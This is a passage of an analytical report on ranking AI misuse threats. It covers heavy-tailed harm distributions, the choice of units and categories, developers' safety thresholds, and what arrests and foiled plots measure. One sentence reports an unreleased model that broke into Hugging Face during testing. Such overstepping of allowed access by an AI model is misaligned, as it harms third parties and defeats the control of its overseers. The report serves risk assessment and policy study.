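# Ranking AI misuse threats when harms are heavy-tailed and data are sparse

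## Frequency, severity and heavy tails

Ranking AI misuse threats helps developers and governments decide which to guard against first. Each item in the ranking is a misuse domain, a category of deliberate harm done with AI, such as cyberattack, biological weapons, fraud or manipulation. The method for comparing domains comes largely from insurance, where analysts multiply how often losses occur by how large they are. In several domains, most of the expected harm may lie in events that have happened rarely or never, so a count of past incidents can put the domains in the wrong order.

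### Who ranks misuse domains, and what hangs on the order

Developers rank domains when they write their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release, lists three areas of capability to track closely: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a capability must create a risk of severe harm, which for OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Within biology and chemistry, OpenAI prioritizes biological evaluations because a biological attack could do more harm than a chemical one.

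Each tracked area has two thresholds. A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. These safeguards cost money. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that new monitoring for OpenAI's most capable training runs adds roughly 20% to their computing load. OpenAI introduced the monitoring after finding that Astra might be Critical and after another unreleased model, during testing, broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

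A domain with no threshold triggers none of this. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the cyber thresholds of three leading developers and found two at OpenAI, one at Google DeepMind and none in the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026.

Governments keep their own lists of risks. *Our Research Agenda*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, names six domains, including cyber misuse, criminal misuse and human influence. The institute chose them for their potential to cause severe and widespread harm or to threaten national security. It has built more than 80 automated evaluations for cyber misuse and is putting more than £15 million into grants for research on solutions across its risk domains. NIST, the US standards agency, has a similar body, the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which concentrates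 on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Laws also influence which risks companies prioritise. To comply with Californian and European rules, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harmful manipulation, which was not among the three areas the company tracked in April 2025.

A standard rule for ranking risks is to weight each impact by its likelihood, then spend effort in proportion to the expected harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks, takes this rule from ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management. Developers have published little evidence that they follow it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found minimal detail on how OpenAI determines severity or probability, and criticized the company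 for modeling risks only after deciding which ones to track.

### Expected annual harm

Frequency is the number of harmful events per year. Severity is the harm one event causes. Expected annual harm is frequency multiplied by mean severity, which insurers call average annual loss.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 859,532 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, according to Anterola and colleagues. If each complaint counts as one event, the mean severity is about $19,300, and frequency times severity equals the $16.6 billion. Suppose, for illustration, that another domain produces a single kind of event, which costs $1 trillion and occurs on average once in 60 years. Its expected annual harm is $1 trillion divided by 60, or about $16.7 billion, nearly the same as the reported losses. But if the large events occur independently and at a constant rate,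 a 20-year record has a 72% chance of containing none of them, while it would contain millions of complaints.

Models of AI risk usually split frequency into two factors. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply the number of times attackers start a given sequence of steps by the probability that they complete it and by the resulting harm. Separating these factors is useful because AI might encourage more attempts, raise the success rate or increase the damage, and an evaluator may have evidence about only one of these.

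*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from what insurers call a compound Poisson process. Events arrive at random at some average rate, each event's loss is drawn from the same severity distribution, and the year's harm is the sum of the losses. The expected harm for the year depends on the severity distribution only through its mean. Estimating it therefore requires estimating that mean, which is surprisingly hard for some distributions.

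### Heights and deaths per attack

The average height of men is easy to estimate because heights vary little. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives the heights of the tallest and shortest adult men on record as 272 cm and 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8. Most men are close to 180 cm tall, so a few hundred measurements are enough for a good estimate, and adding one more man can't change it much.

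Deaths per terrorist attack vary widely. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) examined 9,101 attacks since 1968 that had killed at least one person. The mean was 4.35 deaths and the standard deviation was 31.58, seven times the mean. The deadliest attack, on New York on 11 September 2001, killed 2,749 people, which was 632 times the mean and about 7% of all deaths in the data.

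Clauset and colleagues showed how foreign heavy-tailed distributions are to everyday experience by imagining that American heights followed one with roughly the true average. Nearly 60,000 people would be as tall as the tallest man on record, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. About 180 million would be 17 cm tall.

A severity distribution is heavy-tailed when very large events are rare but account for much of the total harm. Damage from cyberattacks probably follows this pattern. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) says that rare catastrophes are likely to contribute substantially to the expected damage per attack.

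### The power law and its tail index

The simplest mathematical description of a heavy tail is the power law. Let *m* be the size at which the tail starts. The chance that an event exceeds some larger size *x* is then

Pr(X > x) = (m/x)^a

where *a* is the tail index. A low index means a heavy tail. At *a* = 1.4, an event ten times larger is about 25 times less likely to be exceeded; at *a* = 1.1 it is only about 13 times less likely.

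Many papers report the density exponent, which describes how fast the probability density falls with size, instead of the tail index. The density exponent equals the tail index plus 1. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (Clauset and Wiegel, 2009) gives a density exponent of 2.4, plus or minus 0.2, for attacks that killed ten people or more, so the tail index is 1.4. Mistaking 2.4 for the tail index would make very large attacks seem much rarer than the estimate implies.

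The mean is finite only if events become rarer faster than they grow in size, which requires *a* to be above 1. Each tenfold increase in size multiplies the harm per event by 10 and divides the number of events by 10^a. At *a* = 1.4, events between 10*m* and 100*m* therefore add about 40% as much to the mean as events between *m* and 10*m*, the next tenfold band adds 40% of that, and the sum converges. At *a* = 1, every band adds the same amount, so the sum grows without limit. The variance depends on squared sizes, which grow by a factor of 100 at each step, so it is finite only if *a* is above 2.

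For a pure power law with *a* above 1, Newman derives a compact formula, which in terms of the tail index reads

mean severity = a × m / (a − 1)

This gives 3.5*m* at *a* = 1.4 and 11*m* at *a* = 1.1. The table adds two lighter tails for comparison, and its other columns come from the same distribution.

| Tail index *a* | Median event | Mean event | Chance that an event exceeds 100*m* | Share of total harm from the worst 1% of events |
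|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3*m* | 1.5*m* | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5% |
| 2 | 1.4*m* | 2*m* | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| 1.4 | 1.6*m* | 3.5*m* | 1 in 630 | 27% |
| 1.1 | 1.9*m* | 11*m* | 1 in 160 | 66% |

The median event hardly changes between the last two rows, but the mean triples. Two domains with the same frequency and the same *m* could therefore have similar typical incidents even though one has three times the expected annual harm of the other. Even ordinary error in estimating the exponent can move the mean. Clauset and Wiegel give their exponent a margin of 0.2, which allows a mean anywhere from 2.7*m* to 6*m*.

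The intensity of wars between 1816 and 1980, measured in battle deaths per 10,000 people, has an even heavier tail. Newman finds a density exponent equivalent to a tail index of 0.8, which is too low for a finite mean. The average of any actual set of wars is finite, but it varies widely between samples and tends to grow with sample size, so it predicts the next sample's average poorly. Real harm also has a ceiling, if only the number of people alive or the size of the economy. This makes the true mean finite, but it is still hard to estimate because it depends heavily on the size of the worst possible event. With an index of 0.8, and with every event beyond the ceiling counted at the ceiling, the mean is about 16*m* when the ceiling is 1,000*m* and about 75*m* when it is 1,000,000*m*.

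When the variance is infinite, the usual margin of error for an average is unreliable even if the mean is finite, because there is no stable standard deviation from which to calculate it. The same problem can leave insurers short of capital. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems that act on their own, notes that of two risks with the same expected loss, the more variable one requires a much larger reserve, and that with a heavy enough tail a single loss can dwarf the rest of the portfolio.

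Asking experts to estimate the mean directly does not avoid the difficulty. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* used this approach for its cyber scenarios and acknowledges that people find it hard to judge extreme events intuitively. It adds that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount, which catastrophe modellers plot as an exceedance curve.

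The power law is itself an assumption. Newman warns that few real quantities follow one over their whole range, and that some follow a different curve that looks similar. For example, the sizes of American wildfires span six orders of magnitude, but the frequency of the largest fires seems to fall faster than a power law would. An evaluator who extends a power law past the largest recorded event assumes that the frequency of even larger events does not fall off in this way.

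### Sparse, biased and changing data

The argument so far has assumed that the data, however few, are a fair sample from a stable process. Misuse data can fail in three ways, which people often lump together by saying "the data are poor". There may be too few events, the records may misrepresent the events, or the process that produces the events may be changing. Each problem needs a different remedy, and collecting more of the same data helps reliably only when there are too few events.

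*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes historical data on low-probability, high-severity risks as sparse or absent, and suggests that expert elicitation, a structured way of obtaining probabilities from specialists, may have to fill the gap. Murray and colleagues observe that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on their risk, though this bound limits only how frequent attacks have been, not how severe one would be. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a harm threshold for biological misuse but judged the evidence too thin to support any number. Carpenter and colleagues note that some harmful events may also be missing from the analysis because nobody has yet imagined them.

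Bias can be severe even where events are plentiful. The FBI's 859,532 complaints add up to $16.6 billion in losses, about a thirtieth of the estimate that Anterola and colleagues use for global cybercrime damage, which is roughly $500 billion a year with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Under-reporting explains only part of that gap, because the larger figure covers the whole world and includes spending on defence. Another million complaints to the same office would narrow the statistical error around the reported total but would not reveal the unreported losses. The remedy is to measure losses in another way. The $500 billion estimate rests partly on surveys that ask people and businesses whether they have been victims, whether or not they told the police.

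Even a complete and accurate record becomes outdated when the underlying process changes. Suppose that attacks double every year, from 10 to 20, 40, 80 and 160. The five-year average is 62, but next year's figure will be 320 if the trend holds. Severity can also change, and in the opposite direction from frequency. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* finds that AI incidents per unit of use appear to be falling while the largest losses per incident appear to be rising. This combination would make a domain look safer by count as its tail grew heavier. The distribution of deaths per terrorist attack kept its power-law form through the fall of communism and the demise of individual terrorist groups, which is why Clauset and colleagues could pool decades of attacks. There is no comparable assurance of stability for AI misuse. OpenAI wrote most of its framework in December 2023, and Constantin reported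 that by August 2026 the company had concluded that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building.

The remedies can also conflict. Waiting for more events makes the data less sparse, but if the process generating those events is changing, the oldest ones in the longer record involve attackers and tools that no longer exist.

An evaluator first fixes the categories and the unit of harm, then works out what the available records measure, and only then estimates the tail. Next, the evaluator lists possible events with a rate and a loss for each, using scenarios and expert judgement where historical data are lacking, and estimates how far AI changes those numbers. The evaluator uses the results to set priorities for mitigation and reviews those priorities as the evidence and the technology change.

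## Choosing the categories and the unit of harm

An evaluator makes five choices before estimating anything: how to group the harms, what unit to measure them in, whether to count only large single events, whether to count all harm or only what AI adds, and how far ahead to look. Each choice can reverse the ranking of two domains even when evaluators agree on the facts.

### Where one domain ends and the next begins

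Suppose, with invented figures, that cyberattack has an expected annual harm of $90 billion, biological weapons $30 billion and fraud $25 billion, so cyberattack ranks first. If the evaluator splits cyberattack into nine scenarios with $10 billion of harm each, such as data theft, ransomware against small firms and ransomware against large ones, biological weapons rank first, fraud ranks second, and the cyber scenarios fill places three to eleven. A budget for the top two items would then leave out the largest source of harm. Analysts do work at this level of detail. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* contains nine separate cyber models, and the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated 24 risks separately.

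The remedy is to add the scenarios back together before ranking. Their expected annual harms sum exactly to the domain's, even when the scenarios are correlated, as long as each loss is counted only once. But overlaps are common. Anterola and colleagues note that credential theft can be an input to ransomware, so a list containing both may count one victim's loss twice. Tail measures don't add up this way. The 1-in-200-year losses of nine scenarios usually sum to more than the 1-in-200-year loss of the whole domain, because the scenarios' worst years rarely coincide.

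How to group scenarios depends on the decision the ranking will inform. For a developer, a sensible domain is a set of scenarios that the same safeguards would reduce. For example, a filter that blocks questions about growing pathogens does not reduce phishing, so pathogen and phishing scenarios belong in separate domains.

The published lists categorize misuse differently. The table compares the misuse domains in three company frameworks with those in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The table omits loss of control and automated AI research, which several of the documents also cover, because neither is a kind of misuse. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

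| Domain | EU Code of Practice | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes, within CBRN | Yes | Yes, with two thresholds | Yes, within CBRN |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Yes, within CBRN | Research only | No | Yes, within CBRN |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Manipulation | Yes | No | No | Yes |
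| Fraud as a separate domain | No | No | No | No |

OpenAI's entry describes its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI began rewriting the document in August 2026, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but was still applying it in September.

Frameworks differ as much in their reasons for including a domain as in the domains they list. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025), the EU Code's criteria are whether a risk is specific to advanced capabilities, has a significant impact, develops quickly, cascades, is hard to reverse, and is asymmetric in its impact. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path to severe harm, a way to measure the capability, and a threat model in which the harm is severe. The outcome must also be "net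 new", so attackers could not have achieved it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021. The harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a research category partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It dropped persuasion because the risk did not fit its criteria, and argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. In its separate legal framework, OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and does not yet estimate severity and probability for it, as it does for the other three risk categories in that document.

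Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) focuses on the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and is not meant to be comprehensive. In an earlier version, Anthropic wrote that cyber operations could pose serious risks but that the right threshold was unclear. Anterola and colleagues recount that Anthropic then dropped the category without settling the question. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI applied the safeguards for its High threshold. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

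Google DeepMind's criterion is part of its thresholds. A model meets the threshold for cyberattack or CBRN weapons if its help to attackers leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale". This is the closest of the four to a ranking by expected harm. The others also screen domains by how measurable the risk is, who could fix it or how clear the threshold is. A domain's absence from a list is therefore weak evidence that its expected harm is low. Developers are also unlikely to correct omissions, since *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most of twelve developers scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

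### Deaths, dollars or both

Biological attacks mainly threaten lives, while most cybercrime takes money. To put them in one order, an evaluator needs an exchange rate.

Suppose a biological attack that would kill one million people has a 1-in-500 chance of happening each year, or 2,000 expected deaths a year. Suppose also that cyberattacks cost $50 billion a year. If each life is valued at $10 million, the expected biological harm is $20 billion a year and cyberattacks rank first. Raising the value to $100 million per life increases that harm to $200 billion and puts the biological attack first. The two tie at $25 million per life.

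Existing thresholds imply rates both above and below the one at which the two domains tie. OpenAI's legal framework treats more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage as severe, which implies $20 million per death. Its *Preparedness Framework* pairs thousands of deaths or grave injuries with hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or roughly $100 million per person. OpenAI does not present either pair as a value of life. But an evaluator who scored the two domains as multiples of these thresholds would rank cyberattack above biological weapons under the legal framework and below them under the *Preparedness Framework*.

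Anterola and colleagues count biological harm in casualties to avoid what they call "a contestable conversion parameter". They compare it with the legal threshold of 50 deaths, and cyber harm with the threshold of $1 billion. This works for testing whether each domain exceeds its own threshold, but comparing how far each exceeds it reintroduces a conversion rate of $20 million per death. A more transparent method is to report deaths and dollars separately and give the value per life at which the ranking changes, so that readers can compare it with their own.

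Deaths and dollars don't capture some harms. An influence operation that swings an election may kill nobody and cause little financial loss, so a ranking that uses only those units will score it near zero, however serious it is. The evaluator can add a third measure, or leave manipulation unranked and explain why.

The dollar figures must also cover the same kinds of cost. If the cyber estimate includes spending on defence, the biological estimate should include spending on vaccines, surveillance and stockpiles.

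### One catastrophe or millions of small losses

The best available estimate of cybercrime's cost comes from *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the research organization GovAI. The report reviews 27 earlier estimates, which ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. Commercial incentives may have inflated many of the headline figures from security vendors, and other estimates used questionable methods.

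The report builds a new estimate from three independent sources:

- A British government survey of businesses, scaled up to the whole world, gives about $200 billion a year in direct losses and response costs.
- An American academic survey of individuals, also scaled up, gives about $200 billion in direct losses.
- Global spending on cybersecurity, used as a proxy for the cost of defence, adds about $100 billion.

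Together these add up to the $500 billion a year that Anterola and colleagues use (90% interval: $100 billion to $1 trillion). The total covers both hacking and internet-enabled fraud, so an evaluator who ranks fraud separately must split it. It excludes stolen intellectual property, damage to reputations and harm to national security. The scaling relies on GDP and treats British and American victims as representative of victims elsewhere.

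If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, the central estimate, an increase of about 20% would add $100 billion, the level at which some companies call for more safeguards. The required increase would be 100% if cybercrime costs $100 billion a year, and 10% if it costs $1 trillion. OpenAI's wording, "hundreds of billions", suggests a threshold of at least $200 billion, or 40% of the central estimate.

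Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too incomplete to detect such AI-driven increases directly. Victims under-report, definitions of crime change and sources measure losses inconsistently. AI could therefore add $100 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime without the increase showing clearly in any dataset.

Even a detectable increase might not count under current policies, which mostly concern single events. At the FBI's average of about $19,300 per complaint, $100 billion in harm is more than five million separate losses, each far below the $1 billion that OpenAI's legal framework requires from one incident. A $1 billion attack once every ten years would qualify, although its expected annual harm is $100 million, one-thousandth of the $100 billion.

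Suddenness is a reason to act earlier or spend more on a threat, because a pandemic may spread before anyone can respond, while a gradual rise in fraud gives banks and police time to adapt. The evaluator can weigh this when choosing mitigations. Counting only sudden events in the harm estimate sets accumulated harm to zero, which the EU Code may not allow. Lukosiute and colleagues argue that the Code's category of "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" could include AI-enabled growth in many smaller attacks.

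The definition of an event also affects how heavy the tail looks. If criminals break into one software supplier and extort $1 million from each of a thousand of its customers, the attack can be counted as one $1 billion event or as a thousand events that all fall below the threshold. The total loss is the same, but only the first count includes a large event. Grouping losses by common cause, such as one campaign or one exploited flaw, keeps the large event in the data.

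### All harm or only what AI adds

A government dividing a crime-prevention budget needs to know the total harm in each domain, while a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm the model would add. The two measures can rank domains in opposite orders. If one domain causes $500 billion of harm a year and AI adds 5%, AI adds $25 billion. If another causes $10 billion and AI quadruples it, AI adds $30 billion. The first domain then ranks second by added harm, even though its total harm, including AI's contribution, is about 13 times as large.

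The harm a model adds also depends on the baseline it is compared with. For help with known biological threats, OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021. For its novel weapons threshold, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. A later baseline makes the same model look less harmful, because it already includes what older models contribute.

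The problem is worst when each developer compares its model with those already on the market. If five successive models each add $10 billion of annual harm, each developer will count only $10 billion, even though the total grows to $50 billion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken collectively. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, but only if this does not meaningfully raise overall risk and its own safeguards remain stronger than the rival's.

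Defenders also use AI. Gross added harm counts only the help AI gives attackers, while net added harm subtracts the help it gives defenders. Lukosiute and colleagues think the net effect on cybercrime could be beneficial. An evaluator who subtracts defensive benefits in one domain has to subtract them in every domain.

### The time horizon

If every rate stays constant, a longer horizon multiplies all expected harms by the same number and doesn't change their ranking. If harms grow at different rates, the ranking can depend on the horizon. Suppose one domain causes $50 billion of harm every year, and another causes $10 billion in the first year and doubles annually. After four years, the first has caused $200 billion in total and the second $150 billion. After five years, the totals are $250 billion and $310 billion.

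Time horizons matter for AI because capabilities can appear abruptly. None of the models that Anterola and colleagues list from February 2026 or earlier completed the 32-step network attack, but two models did so in April. An evaluator who ranked domains in February using only demonstrated abilities would have put the attack's chance of success at zero.

The time horizon should match how long the decision lasts. A company that hosts its own model can change the safeguards within days, so a year may be long enough. It cannot recall a model once it has published the weights, so the estimate should cover the years people will keep using that model.

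### A common scale for cyber and biological harm

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, by Anterola and colleagues, proposes making company thresholds comparable by translating them into expected harm. The method uses the formula of Murray and colleagues (attempts times chance of success times harm) to calculate expected harm for each type of attack with and without AI, then adds up the differences. A further multiplier for how the developer releases the model equals 1 for access through a public interface, is lower for restricted access, and can exceed 1 for published weights.

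For cyberattack, the paper divides the $500 billion baseline among ten attack pathways. It estimates that a publicly available model with the abilities of Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion of harm a year. To bring this below $1 billion, restrictions would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public release. Even with a baseline of $100 billion, the added harm would be about $13.6 billion a year.

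The ranking of pathways within that total is much less reliable. About 73% of the added harm comes from common attacks such as phishing and business email fraud, but the authors acknowledge that this dominance is a modelling choice, because they chose the split among pathways to sum to the baseline. They also assume that AI gives defenders no benefit. If it helped defenders cancel half of the added harm from common attacks, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. The release multipliers are the authors' judgements, and they do not carry the uncertainty in their inputs through to the result.

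The largest gap is in biology. The paper describes six stages of a biological attack and explains how to combine their probabilities, but gives no value for the number of attempts or the harm per success. The later stages, formulation and delivery, have no generally accepted tests of how much AI helps. Biological attack therefore has no number on the common scale, so the method cannot yet rank it against cyberattack, which does. The paper doesn't cover manipulation. It also assumes a single average harm for each successful cyberattack, which is the hardest quantity to estimate when harms are heavy-tailed.

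The lowest level of the proposed safeguard trigger applies when a model's success rate on the 32-step attack is distinguishable from zero under a fixed computing budget. The trigger does not depend on these dollar figures, so an auditor can check whether a model has reached that level without an agreed estimate of the cost of cybercrime. However, the result does not measure how cyberattack compares with other domains.

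### A specification to write first

Before looking at any estimates, the evaluator should write down the five choices and the decision they serve. Otherwise, they could easily settle on whichever definitions produce the order they expect. They should also record the most reasonable alternative to each choice, so they can later rerun the ranking and see which positions depend on the definitions. A developer's version might read as follows.

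| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which safeguards to fund before the next model release |
| Domains | Cyberattack, fraud, biological weapons, chemical weapons, manipulation, other; phishing that takes money from individuals counts as fraud |
| Unit | Deaths and dollars separately, then combined at $10 million and $100 million per life; response costs count, defence spending does not |
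| Events | Losses of every size count; losses from one campaign or one exploited flaw form one event |
| Baseline | Harm beyond what attackers could do with the tools of 2021, minus AI's benefit to defenders |
| Horizon | Each of the next three years, reported separately |

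## What arrests, disrupted plots and banned accounts measure

For many misuse domains, the most accessible records are counts of arrests, foiled plots or banned accounts. These are proxy indicators, which an evaluator can use in place of a measure of the harm itself. They depend on how hard police and companies look as well as on what attackers do, so the counts can rise whether harm is rising or falling.

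### How arrests can rise while harm falls

All these counts follow the same identity:

recorded cases = attempts × chance of detection × chance of being recorded

The last two factors differ because a detected case can still be missing from the count. For example, an intelligence agency may keep a foiled plot secret, or prosecutors may charge the plotters with an ordinary crime.

The table compares two invented domains, A and B. It assumes that detection always stops the attempt and leads to one recorded arrest.

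| | Domain A | Domain B | Domain A with detection doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Share stopped | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| Arrests | 200 | 1 | 400 |
| Attempts that get through | 800 | 9 | 600 |
| Harm from each | $10,000 | $50 million | $10,000 |
| Total harm | $8 million | $450 million | $6 million |

A leads to 200 times as many arrests as B, although B does 56 times as much harm. If the police double their detection rate in A, arrests rise to 400 and harm falls by a quarter. Arrests would also rise to 400 if criminals made twice as many attempts and the police still stopped 20% of them, but harm would then rise to $16 million.

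Under the table's assumptions, the harm that gets through is

harm = arrests × (1 − d) / d × harm per attempt that gets through

where *d* is the chance of detection. The middle term is 4 when police stop 20% of attempts and 9 when they stop 10%. Arrest statistics supply only the first of the three terms.

### What studies of foiled plots found

Terrorism researchers have compiled lists of failed plots as well as successful attacks. *The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) lists 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets between 1987 and October 2010, drawn from press reports, government statements and court records. Police, intelligence agencies or other outsiders stopped 128 of them. Another 15 failed during the attempt, and the plotters called off nine. It is unclear from the public sources what happened in the remaining 24.

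Of the 128 plots stopped from outside, 89 were domestic, and 66 of those came to light at least partly through informants, undercover agents or tips from the public. Intercepted communications helped in 11 cases and chance encounters, such as traffic stops, in eight. Informants and tips are less likely to expose people who plan alone and confide in nobody, so plots by such people are probably under-represented among those foiled.

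The list contains 55 plots from before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and 121 from after, a rise from about 4 a year to about 13. More people may have been plotting, but the authorities were also looking harder. Dahl adds that in the first years after 2001 officials were anxious to make arrests quickly, which sometimes produced weak cases against groups that had not got far. Early arrests can raise the count by adding plots that people would have given up anyway.

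Totals also depend on what the compiler includes. *40 Terror Plots Foiled Since 9/11* (Carafano and Zuckerman, 2011) lists about a third as many plots as Dahl counted after 2001, although it covers almost a year more. Dahl used a wider scope that included plots against Americans abroad. Carafano and Zuckerman present the absence of another large attack as a counterterrorism success. Dahl observes that officials cite foiled plots as evidence both that the threat is real and that their policies work.

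A detection rate cannot be calculated from a list of failed plots alone. Dahl acknowledges that informants may also have been present in groups whose attacks succeeded, which his data could not show. *American jihadi terrorism* (2016), which compared homicides with unsuccessful plots, found that few earlier studies had made such direct quantitative comparisons.

START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, published a later comparison, *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), which covers 121 plots between 1993 and 2017. The report classes a plot as foiled if someone intervened, as failed if the plotters made a mistake or changed their minds, and as successful if the planned violence took place, whatever the death toll. One plot can belong to several classes. Outsiders wholly or partly foiled 82% of the plots, and 25 plots at least partly succeeded.

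The 82% figure is not a reliable estimate of the chance of detection because it comes from public sources, which may omit plots that intelligence agencies stopped in secret and plots that people abandoned. Including the plots stopped in secret would raise the foiled share, and including the abandoned ones would lower it.

The chance of detection also varied with the type of attack. About 21% of all the plots had some success, compared with 63% of those by people whom START classed as lone wolves or possible lone wolves. Bombings were more common among the foiled plots and armed assaults among the successful ones, so a tally of foiled plots would overstate bombing's share of successful attacks. If detection varies this much among jihadist plots in one country, an evaluator has little reason to assume that it is the same for fraud and biological weapons.

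### Undercover operations and unknown severity

Undercover operations complicate even the count of attempts. Investigators discovered 61 of the plots in START's data when the plotters first communicated their intent, and let 12 of these run to the final stage. In most of those 12, undercover officers supplied inert weapons and waited for the suspect to collect them or try to set off a fake bomb. Such an operation shows that the suspect was willing to attack, but not that the suspect could have obtained a working bomb without help. START notes that early detection has drawn criticism over possible entrapment.

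Dahl's account of a plot against Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, shows how much can depend on investigators. In 2006 a shop employee copying a video for customers saw men in it firing what looked like automatic rifles, and called the police. The FBI placed two informants in the group, watched it for 15 months, and made the arrests after two of the men tried to buy machine guns at an informant's apartment. A court convicted five men of conspiring to kill military personnel, and a sixth pleaded guilty to a lesser charge. An evaluator cannot infer from the verdict how likely the group was to find another seller.

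An evaluator can count a sting as a fraction of an attack. If the suspect in each of 12 stings had a one-in-ten chance of succeeding alone, the stings count as 1.2 attacks. The fraction is a judgement, and the evaluator should state it openly, because counting all 12 stings in full also makes a judgement, that every suspect would have succeeded alone.

The harm a foiled plot would have done is even harder to judge. Some cases that officials publicized as foiled plots involved no planned attack. The FBI arrested six men from Lackawanna, near Buffalo, in 2002 because they had trained at an al-Qaeda camp and one had sent a suspicious email about a "very huge" meal. Investigators found no firm evidence that the men intended an attack, and they pleaded guilty to supporting terrorism. Plotters also often discuss operations far beyond their means. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September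 11 attacks, claimed a part in at least 30 plots.

Suppose that police foil 50 plots, of which 49 would each have killed five people and one aimed to kill 3,000. If an evaluator assumes the large plot would have succeeded, the 50 plots represent 3,245 deaths. If the evaluator gives it a 1% chance of success, the expected total is 275, so this one judgement changes the total by a factor of about 12.

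Foiled plots provide evidence of intent and methods. Security Today's *Analysis of 15 Failed Terrorist Plots Against Surface Transportation* (2012) covers research on 13 foiled plots and two failed attacks. Brian Jenkins, one of the investigators, said such cases offer insight into terrorists' ambitions and clues to new tactics and weapons. An evaluator can use them to add to the list of possible scenarios, then estimate separately how likely and how harmful each would be.

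### Arrests and attacks in Europe

Indicators in official statistics also move in different directions. According to Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026), EU countries reported 45 completed, failed and foiled attacks in 2025, down from 58 in 2024, while arrests rose from 449 to 486 and deaths from five to six. Each column of the 2025 breakdown gives a different order.

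| Type of terrorism | All attacks | Completed attacks | Deaths | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jihadist | 24 | 9 | 5 | 347 |
| Left-wing and anarchist | 12 | 11 | 0 | 13 |
| Right-wing | 5 | 1 | 1 | 43 |
| Ethno-nationalist and separatist | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| Other or not specified | 4 | 1 | 0 | 49 |

Left-wing and anarchist attackers completed the most attacks but had the fewest arrests. They mostly targeted buildings and vehicles, and no victims were reported. Jihadists account for most of the deaths and arrests, but police made only 64 of the 347 jihadist arrests on suspicion of preparing or committing an attack. Another 91 were for propaganda. No separatist attacks were recorded that year, but seven of the 34 separatist arrests were for committing an attack, presumably in earlier years.

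Late reporting can also exaggerate a trend. The 2023 total of 120 attacks includes 26 separatist attacks that took place in France in 2021 and 2022. The fall to 58 attacks in 2024 is a drop of 52% with those 26 included and 38% without them.

An arrest is also stronger evidence in some categories than in others. In 2025, courts acquitted 12% of defendants in concluded jihadist cases and 59% in left-wing and anarchist cases, although the second figure is based on only 22 verdicts. Each country counts attacks and arrests under its own legal definition of terrorism, so countries can record similar acts differently. Europol suggests that the rise in arrests may reflect effective policing, and warns against judging the threat only by attacks, arrests, casualties or geography.

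### What a banned account shows

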